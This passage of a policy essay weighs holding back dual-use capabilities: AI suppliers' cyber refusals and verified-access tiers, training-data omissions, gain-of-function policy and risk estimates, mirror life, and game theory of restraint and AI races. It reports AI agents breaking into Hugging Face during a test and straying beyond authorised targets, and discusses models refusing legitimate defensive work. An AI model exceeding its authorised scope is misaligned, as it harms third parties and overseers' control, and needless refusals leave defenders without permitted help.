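Defenders routinely scan private code for common vulnerabilities, and doing so contributes little to an attack. Asking the model to write an exploit for what it finds contributes much more, and asking it to find targets and run the exploit against them provides nearly the whole attack. A rule against "hacking" might block all three requests, while a rule based on content could allow the first and refuse the last. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues describe allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit.

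Context also changes the ratings. Two of the requests were for help making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard classifications of attack techniques put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as less harmful and more common among legitimate users, because ordinary programs often start that way and antivirus software is likely to catch misuse. They thought misuse on the Cisco device would be harder to detect.

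The framework does not specify which requests a supplier should refuse. Linder and colleagues relied on human experts for the ratings and had no automatic method to replace them, and the experts sometimes disagreed. When experts rated Saebo and colleagues' demonstrations, pairs gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If two specialists disagree about safety in about one case in six, a model trained on their judgements will refuse some requests that a reasonable expert would allow. The framework also assesses each request without the rest of the conversation or the user's history.

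### Checking who is asking

Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, while Linder and colleagues want them to ignore unsupported claims. A supplier can satisfy both by checking the claim outside the conversation, and Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more access.

OpenAI started a pilot of this kind in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Under the rules in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), approved defenders met fewer refusals when they analysed malware or checked patches, but the safeguards still blocked actions such as stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems.

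In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, acknowledging in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its ordinary safeguards can block legitimate defence. The Blue tier removes the system that screens requests to a general model, and the Red tier provides models trained specifically for security work. On a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model under Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red 95.0%. Passing the Blue check therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work, though OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty and risk, so they aren't typical of defenders' daily work.

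Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities. An open-source maintainer can apply for it with a photo ID and a paid subscription, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

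Early access seems to have helped those who had it a great deal. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners and counts all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI's newest security model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla has fixed many of them.

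Many defenders still lack this access. People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply at all, and individuals can't go beyond the lowest tier, which rules out a freelance tester who needs to write exploits for clients. A small testing firm without public credentials must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join yet. A company also can't offer its own customers a product that lets them prompt the less restricted model, so a business that buys its security from such a company gets a more limited service.

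OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved customers, with wider access to follow, and Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders before anyone else. Waiting for access matters most to people who did not expect to need help. A company planning ahead can easily wait two days for a review, but that is slow for one that already has intruders in its network. Anthropic aims to complete reviews for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made them take longer.

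Suppliers can also help defenders without giving them a less restricted model. Anthropic (2026) runs OSS-Scanner, the free service that curl joined, and sends engineers to organisations that protect power, water and transport systems. This avoids the problem of access, but someone still has to check the results. Anthropic concedes that its partners' discoveries have not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

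Loosening the safeguards is risky even when every user is honest, because the model itself might do something its user did not want. OpenAI acknowledges this risk of misalignment as well as the risk of misuse, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an example of misalignment. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher authorises, and Riley reports that it strayed in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. If that holds in real use, giving defenders a permissive model should do less harm, which would weaken one reason for refusing them.

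### Abilities left out in training

A supplier can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. This appeals most to developers of open-weight models, who can't check who is using a model once people have downloaded it.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model kept about nine-tenths of its score, so the omission probably made little difference to defenders or attackers. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new release still gave attackers far more capability than the omission removed.

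A single score can't show whether attackers or defenders lost more. Defenders lost almost nothing if the missing tenth consisted of tasks that only an intruder needs, but they lost something they use every day if it consisted of understanding how attacks work. To find out, one would have to test the model with and without the omitted material, and compare how much its performance drops on defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws, with how much its attack skills drop.

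Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has a much sharper gap. It learned from the DNA of organisms across the tree of life, and scientists can use it to predict the effects of mutations or design new sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) that the resulting model's predictions about mutations in human viruses were close to random.

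This matters little to most users, such as someone studying inherited cancer, but it hinders people who work on viral disease. Someone who wants to know which mutations might help a virus escape a vaccine gets no useful prediction from Evo 2, even if they prove that they work for a public health agency. A supplier can lift a refusal for a verified user or correct it after complaints, but it has to train the model further to restore a missing ability.

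An omission can also be harder to notice than a refusal. A defender whose request is refused knows to look elsewhere, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still produce an answer. A virologist who did not know what Evo 2's developers had left out could mistake a nearly random prediction for a reliable one. Even a virologist who knew about the omission would have to use another model or test the mutations in a laboratory.

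## Gain-of-function research, where the tool is itself a danger

Evo 2's developers left viral genomes out of its training data to hinder misuse. Experiments on live viruses carry another danger, because a virus can escape from a laboratory by accident. A scientist who declines to make a dangerous virus prevents every accident it could have caused. In the net-loss formula, this counts towards *g*, the gain from abstaining, which premise 4 assumes is too small to outweigh the lost protection.

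Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such work is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists with differing views found at a workshop that such experiments are a very small fraction of biological research (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*).

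### Two experiments on bird flu

By 2011 the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the fear that it would mutate to do so. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, set out to learn whether it could. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

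Both groups considered the work defensive. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they were looking for genetic markers that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses. Supporters also hoped the results would help in choosing which vaccines to prepare. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that the changes in Fouchier's virus all existed in nature already, though not all in one strain, so evolution might have been heading toward the same combination.

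In this argument, evolution takes the place of the attacker, and premise 1 becomes the claim that the virus may well evolve in nature anyway. That is plausible for a bird flu that already infects people, but much less plausible for a virus that nobody expects to arise outside a laboratory.

A US advisory board asked the journals to remove details that could help someone misuse the research, though it had no legal power to insist. In March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to recommend publishing a revised version of one article in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other.

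### From a 60-day pause to a funding ban

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important but wanted time for a public debate. This was principled abstention, and because the leading groups stopped together, none had to worry much about falling behind the others. They ended the pause a year later.

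In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding gain-of-function research on H5N1. Two of them were that no safer method could answer the same question and that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls the second of these the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. If a virus would almost certainly never exist without the research, studying it mainly protects people from a danger the research created.

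The next pause followed a series of accidents, none involving enhanced viruses. In 2014, US government laboratories shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. That October the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. MERS is a coronavirus that had been killing people in the Middle East since 2012. An agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

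The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had then exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, had complained that the pause stopped his work on a mouse model of MERS. Ordinary mice do not get ill from the virus, and vaccines and drugs are hard to test without an animal that does.

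Some scientists also worried about how long the pause would last. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) warned that important work might never happen or move elsewhere. It pointed out that the advisory board had proposed rules for dual-use research in 2007 and that the government had adopted none until the H5N1 controversy almost five years later.

In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the review covered enhanced pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but not viruses as they occur in nature. Critics disliked the secrecy, and Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, wanted the government to publish its reviews before the experiments began.

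A new policy in May 2024 extended special review to more experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and one of the best-known critics of this research, gave the policy an A minus in a New York Times interview (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), but he was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects. Epstein criticized the policy for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle.

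A year later, in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in some foreign countries and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. NIH implemented the order in *Implementation Update* (2025). The White House then missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

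The United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct one. A single independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Research done entirely on computers is exempt unless it involves foreign countries or organisations that the government considers a concern.

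The ban does not yet cover privately funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls, said the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. How strict the ban is in practice will depend largely on what reviewers count as serious harm to society.

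NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended in 2025 on hold until the agency issues its own guidance. The policy sets the deadline for that guidance at 120 days in one place, which fell in mid-November, and at 180 days in another, which falls in January 2027. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that critics of H5N1 research fear. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

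These pauses hindered defenders more than their designers intended. The first was meant to last 60 days and lasted a year, the second lasted over three years, and the third has lasted about a year and a half. The government's pauses also halted work far less dangerous than the H5N1 experiments, much as AI suppliers refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are reasons to define more carefully which experiments to pause and to review exemptions faster, but they don't show that stopping the most dangerous experiments was a mistake.

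### Two estimates of the danger

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the 2014 pause with a calculation. Expected deaths in a year of work at one laboratory are the product of five numbers:

expected deaths = chance that a worker gets infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × share of people who catch it × world population × share of those infected who die.

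US records showed four accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a weakened virus would kill 1% of those infected, and that the worst would kill 60%, like the known human cases of H5N1. The lowest and highest values give:

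- 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 1,700 deaths
- 0.002 × 0.60 × 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.9 million deaths

Their published range is similar, with a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They put the toll of the mildest pandemic at 2 million, but multiplying their own factors gives about 17 million.) A second set of records, from laboratories of the US infectious-disease institute, showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, which led to an estimate of 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

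Lipsitch and Inglesby presented this as an illustration for others to correct. They noted that most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. However, the 2,044 laboratory-years covered laboratories with lower and higher containment, which could make the infection rate look too low.

Fouchier started from the same US records and reached a very different answer for his own laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he first observed that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, which put the chance below one in 70,000 per worker-year. He then made three reductions:

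- Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs cut the chance tenfold.
- Vaccination prevented 65% of the remaining infections.
- Antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure prevented 80% of those that were left.

With ten people allowed into the laboratory, that meant less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier also estimated that three factors together made an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread. Vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus, quarantine would cut their contacts a hundredfold, and a virus adapted to ferrets would be at most half as transmissible in people. By his reckoning, an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

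| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of both in a laboratory-year | about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million-fold |

The largest part of the gap comes from what happens after someone is infected. Fouchier multiplies the safeguards as if they failed independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose staff notice nine exposures in ten, and drugs then prevent 80% of the infections that would follow. The unnoticed tenth gets no drugs, so it accounts for over a third of the infections that still occur. Those workers go home as usual. Even if quarantine cuts the other infected workers' contacts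 a hundredfold, average contacts per infected worker fall less than threefold. Correcting for this alone would raise Fouchier's result more than 30-fold. Unnoticed exposures would also weaken his assumption about how much virus workers shed.

The absence of recorded viral infections is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) apply a standard statistical rule that, with no recorded infections, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is about 0.15%, not much below their original figure of 0.2%. They add that accidental viral infections had occurred in laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that many accidents go unreported.

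Fouchier's case against the highest death tolls is stronger. H5N1's recorded death rate leaves out people with mild infections who never saw a doctor, and no ferret died after catching his virus through the air. He was also right that a figure for an average laboratory may overstate the risk at a much better one. But he admits that nobody had measured how well the individual safeguards worked, so his tenfold reduction in risk for cabinets and training is an assumption. He also had a stake in the outcome, since the pause threatened his own field.

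The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later made a much more detailed assessment for NIH. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This range covers the whole country, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's similar-looking figure covers one laboratory. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two of its assessors, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research on laboratory safety, which suggests the evidence was thin.

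### How much protection would justify the risk?

Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. His conclusion holds even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures for a single laboratory, but the research is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from natural pandemics than it adds through accidents and misuse.

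One natural pandemic every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% a year. On Gryphon's range, doubled to include misuse, the research adds about 0.004 to 0.2 percentage points. If both kinds of pandemic would be equally deadly, the research must reduce the natural risk by between 0.1% and 6% to offset the risk it adds. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would have to reduce it by about 3% to 30%, before counting misuse. If a laboratory virus would kill ten times as many people as a natural one, these required reductions are ten times as large. On Fouchier's figures, almost any reduction would be enough.

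These demands could be met, except at the top of that range. A few weeks' extra warning of a pandemic could easily save more than 6% of the people the pandemic would have killed. So the argument depends heavily on whether the experiments would provide that warning.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, doubted that a list of dangerous mutations would help surveillance much. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a mutation that is dangerous in one strain may be harmless in another, and the list can mislead. Surveillance was also too slow and patchy to make good use of such a list. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported over 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu involving more than 5 million birds, but a major public database received only about 1,400 full or partial H5N1 sequences from birds.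 Most were over eight months old when they appeared.

Even a clear warning might not change what governments did. Another bird flu, H7N9, had already infected people and spread through the air between ferrets without laboratory enhancement, but most live-bird markets in China stayed open. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American the following year that no method of predicting pandemic risk had ever identified a strain before it caused a pandemic.

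The benefit for vaccines was doubtful too. Lipsitch and Galvani cite vaccine developers who said that many, if not all, vaccines had been made without a detailed understanding of how a virus spreads. A vaccine against a laboratory strain might not match the strain that emerged from nature. They thought the money would be better spent on a universal flu vaccine, which would work against many strains.

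Making the virus was the only way to prove that H5N1 could spread between mammals, which some experts had doubted. This proof might have persuaded governments to prepare, but several were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the experiments had changed anyone's preparations.

Supporters also argued that nobody can foresee what basic research will lead to. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, said this made it hard to weigh the risks and benefits accurately. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that money spent on other experiments could bring unexpected benefits as well. Judging how much an AI tool helps defenders also requires comparing it with the alternatives.

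The alternatives include computer models, comparisons of viruses from birds and people, and laboratory work on single viral proteins that cannot infect anyone. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that these are usually cheaper, so researchers can test many more variants. They conceded that a full understanding of transmission will eventually require whole viruses. Studying one protein at a time can also mislead if a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. Still, their case that safer work offers most of the practical benefit is persuasive, since better surveillance and broader vaccines would help against whichever strain emerged. It is a judgement about where money would do most good, and nobody has tested it by funding the two programmes side by side.

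### Mirror life

Mirror life doesn't exist yet, so scientists can still keep it from everyone by not creating it. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell.

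They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They thought building one was probably at least a decade away.

Here premise 1 fails, because no attacker has the tool and making it would take highly skilled scientists years. Premise 2 is weak too. There is no natural mirror disease to defend against, so the "No Blue Sky" principle would rule out the work. Researchers hope to make long-lasting drugs from mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly. But chemists can already make these molecules without a living mirror cell, and the 38 scientists did not ask them to stop.

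The US policy of July 2026 treats creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the federal government won't fund it. But no government had passed a law against it by September, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it. A funding ban in one country can't stop a private laboratory or a foreign government. Publicity may also have given more people the idea. The scientists accepted that risk, presumably because a quiet agreement among themselves would not have bound anyone else working towards a mirror cell.

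Abstaining also means giving up less now than it will later. Hardly anyone makes a living from mirror bacteria, and no hospital uses a treatment based on them, whereas a ban on H5N1 experiments takes work away from existing laboratories.

### Which conditions hold for AI in cyber defence

The case for abstaining is strongest when attackers lack the tool, an accident would be severe, and a safer substitute gives most of the protection. Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions. The H5N1 experiments met the first two, at least outside any state biological weapons programme, and probably met most of the third. Tuberculosis research fits much less well, because an accident could usually be contained and stopping the work could delay treatments for people who are already ill.

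AI tools for finding software flaws mostly fail the first condition, because open-weight models trail the best public ones by only months. A laboratory's unreleased models come closer to meeting it, as long as nobody steals them.

The second condition depends on what the tool can do without a person's approval. If a maintainer uses a model to read a copy of the source code, the worst accident is likely to be wasted time or a bad patch. An agent that can attack live systems is more dangerous. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Even then, people could shut the agents down and repair the damage. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading around the world, although an AI agent that copied itself between machines would be harder to stop than OpenAI's were.

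Whether a substitute exists depends on the defender. An organisation that only runs other people's software can protect itself fairly well by installing patches promptly, but a small project with no expert reviewers has nothing nearly as good as a model for finding its own flaws.

The H5N1 debate therefore offers little support to a maintainer who refuses to scan code with a public model. It is more relevant to a company deciding whether to train an agent that breaks into networks unsupervised. The company could apply the health department's 2013 test and ask whether a less dangerous system would serve the same purpose. If defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, an agent that works only on copies of their code may give them most of the protection, and it could not break into anyone's network by accident.

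## What one side's restraint does to the other side

A company that builds a safer agent instead of one that breaks into networks avoids some accidents. It may also influence its rivals, although premise 4 assumes that any such influence is too small to matter. Let *x* be the amount that one actor holds back, and *m* the amount that others hold back in response to each unit. Total restraint is then

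*x*(1 + *m*).

Here *m* is the amount others cut back for each unit the abstainer cuts back. If they ignore the abstainer, *m* is zero. If they match it, *m* is one and the total reduction doubles. If they do more because the abstainer does less, *m* is negative, and below −1 their increase exceeds the abstainer's reduction. Researchers have modelled such responses for arms races, pollution and AI development, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what the other side wants.

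### Two games

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses two games to explain why states that would all prefer peace may still arm against each other. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, that hunter gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

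The players here are two firms, each deciding whether to build a dangerous tool. Jervis ranked the outcomes but gave them no points, so the points here are invented to match his ranking.

| What happens | Points for the firm, prisoner's dilemma | Points for the firm, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 3 |
| The firm builds, its rival holds back | 3 | 2 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| The firm holds back, its rival builds | 0 | 0 |

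In the prisoner's dilemma, building is better whatever the rival does. A firm that builds scores 3 points instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Compared with both firms building, a firm that holds back alone loses one point and its rival gains two. The rival has no reason to follow, so *m* is zero.

In the stag hunt, a firm that sees its rival hold back gets 3 points by holding back too and 2 by building. If the first firm can show that it is holding back, the second will do the same, and *m* is one. If neither can see the other's choice, holding back is the better choice only for a firm that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back.

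People can also miss the chance to cooperate because they never consider it. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it recommended building.

It is often unclear whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt when the same players meet repeatedly, because a firm that builds now may lose its rival's restraint later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that people who want their own side to race towards human-level AI treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes this. It argues that racing is against a country's own interest because it makes a catastrophe more likely and makes opponents more likely to race.

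If a catastrophe would be worse than losing the race, the game may instead be Chicken. A firm that is sure its rival will build should then hold back to avoid the catastrophe. But a rival that expects this can safely go ahead, so the firm's restraint may protect both of them from catastrophe while rewarding the rival for its recklessness.

### When holding back alone is cheap

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove arms races more than anything else. The stag hunt shows how much this fear matters. If holding back alone brought 0.9 points instead of 0, a firm would only have to think its rival about 9% likely to cooperate, rather than 50%, for holding back to be worthwhile.

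A state can show restraint unilaterally with little risk to its security under two conditions. The first is that defence has the advantage, so the state can wait to see what others do and still protect itself. The second is that people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so the state can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbours, who can judge its intentions from what it buys.

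Fortresses come close to meeting the second condition, because nobody can move one into enemy territory. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, even though they can only hit planes that come within range.

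A dual-use tool fails the second condition almost by definition. Someone who learns that a firm has bought an AI flaw-finder can't tell whether the firm will use it to repair its own programs or to break into somebody else's. A firm that gives up the tool also loses protection as well as the ability to attack, so this kind of restraint requires an unusually large sacrifice.

Designers can sometimes restore part of the distinction between offensive and defensive tools. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the back, so that they could not start a fight. An AI agent that can work only on copies of its owner's code is a modern equivalent, if outsiders can verify that limit.

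Neither game describes criminals. A ransomware gang doesn't want mutual restraint, because it earns its living by attacking. It will attack whether or not a defender uses AI, and more often if the defender's refusal makes attacks easier. Rival firms and states may fear the same disaster or arms race, which would give them a reason to reciprocate, though they still may not. Jervis thinks British leaders, anxious to avoid another needless war, mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances they could satisfy.

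### When others do more because one does less

Even parties that want the same thing may respond to one another's restraint by doing less themselves. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) modelled a country that cuts its pollution by more than its own interest requires. Each country benefits from everyone's cuts, so when one cuts more, the others cut less. Varian's self-interested defenders respond to one another's efforts in the same way.

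Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, put numbers on this model for an experiment. At first, one country cuts emissions by 30 units and four others cut 47 each, for a total of 218. For each of the four, cutting one more unit is worth 500 minus the total, or 282, and costs six times what that country already cuts, which is also 282, so none of the four wants to change.

Now suppose the first country cuts 40 instead of 30. If the others stayed at 47, the total would be 228, and another unit would be worth only 272 to each of them, less than the 282 it costs. So they reduce their cuts to 46 each, where the value and the cost are both 276. The first country's extra cut of 10 leads the others to pollute 4 units more between them, so total cuts rise by only 6, and *m* is −0.4.

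Hoel also considered a country that cuts its pollution before international negotiations. The early cut weakens its position in the talks, and the countries may then agree to such small reductions that total pollution ends up higher than if the first country had waited. A laboratory that gives up a dangerous project before talks with its rivals may similarly have less to bargain with.

Hoel assumed the other countries were selfish, and deliberately left open whether a good example might change their behaviour. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 24 groups of five economics students. In half of the groups, one student chose first and the others could see the choice. These leaders mostly began near the level that would have been best for the whole group, but few of the others followed, and most exploited the leaders. The students played anonymously for small sums after a lesson on the incentive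 to free-ride, so governments with reputations to protect might behave better. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that a good example is enough.

Attackers would respond like Hoel's countries only if they noticed the restraint, valued the protection it brings, and were already holding back partly for the sake of that protection. They could then hold back less, because the other side's restraint would provide some of it. A ransomware gang meets at most the first condition. Two AI laboratories that both fear a disaster could meet all three, so one might spend less on safety after seeing the other spend more.

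Attackers can also respond through the market, even if they don't care about anyone's safety. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) distinguishes free riding from two other responses to a cut in pollution. Dirty production can move to other countries, and changes in people's incomes can alter how much they will pay for a cleaner environment.

One side's restraint can also lower prices for the other. When rich countries burn less fuel, it gets cheaper, which encourages other countries to burn more. The spread of cleaner technology has the opposite effect, but Bosetti and De Cian find in *A Good Opening* that it doesn't make up for cheaper fuel when the rich countries aim to halve their emissions by 2050. Similarly, customers who refuse an AI service leave more computing capacity for everyone else, including any attackers who use it. One maintainer's refusal would be far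 too small to affect the price, but a boycott by half the software industry might lower it.

### Racing for the same prize

When one AI developer drops out of a race, its rivals may change how carefully they work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

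A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 for thinking it as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each settles on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk is therefore

1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

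With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk falls from 80% with five teams to 75% with four. When one team drops out, each remaining team is more likely to win, and therefore to suffer from its own carelessness, so it takes slightly more care.

This can reverse when each team knows its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When skill matters a lot, with *μ* at 12 and enmity still at 1, the risk rises from 0.21% to 0.25% if one of five teams leaves.

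The weak assumption here is that all the teams are alike, so the one that leaves is no more careful than the rest. To see how much this matters, we can assume that one of the five teams always chooses complete safety, and re-solve the case in which nobody knows any team's capabilities. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| Enmity | Importance of skill, *μ* | Five ordinary teams | Four ordinary teams and a careful one | Four ordinary teams |
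|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% | 23% | 25% |

When *μ* and enmity are both 1, the careful team hardly ever wins, so its leaving makes almost no difference. When *μ* is 3, it wins one race in nine, but the other teams cut more corners to beat it, and the world is safer if it leaves. When enmity is 0.2, the other teams have little reason to overtake a team that would do the job safely, so they take more care while it is there. Its departure then raises the risk from 23% to 25%. In this version of the model, the careful team's effect on safety depends heavily on how much its rivals would mind losing to it.

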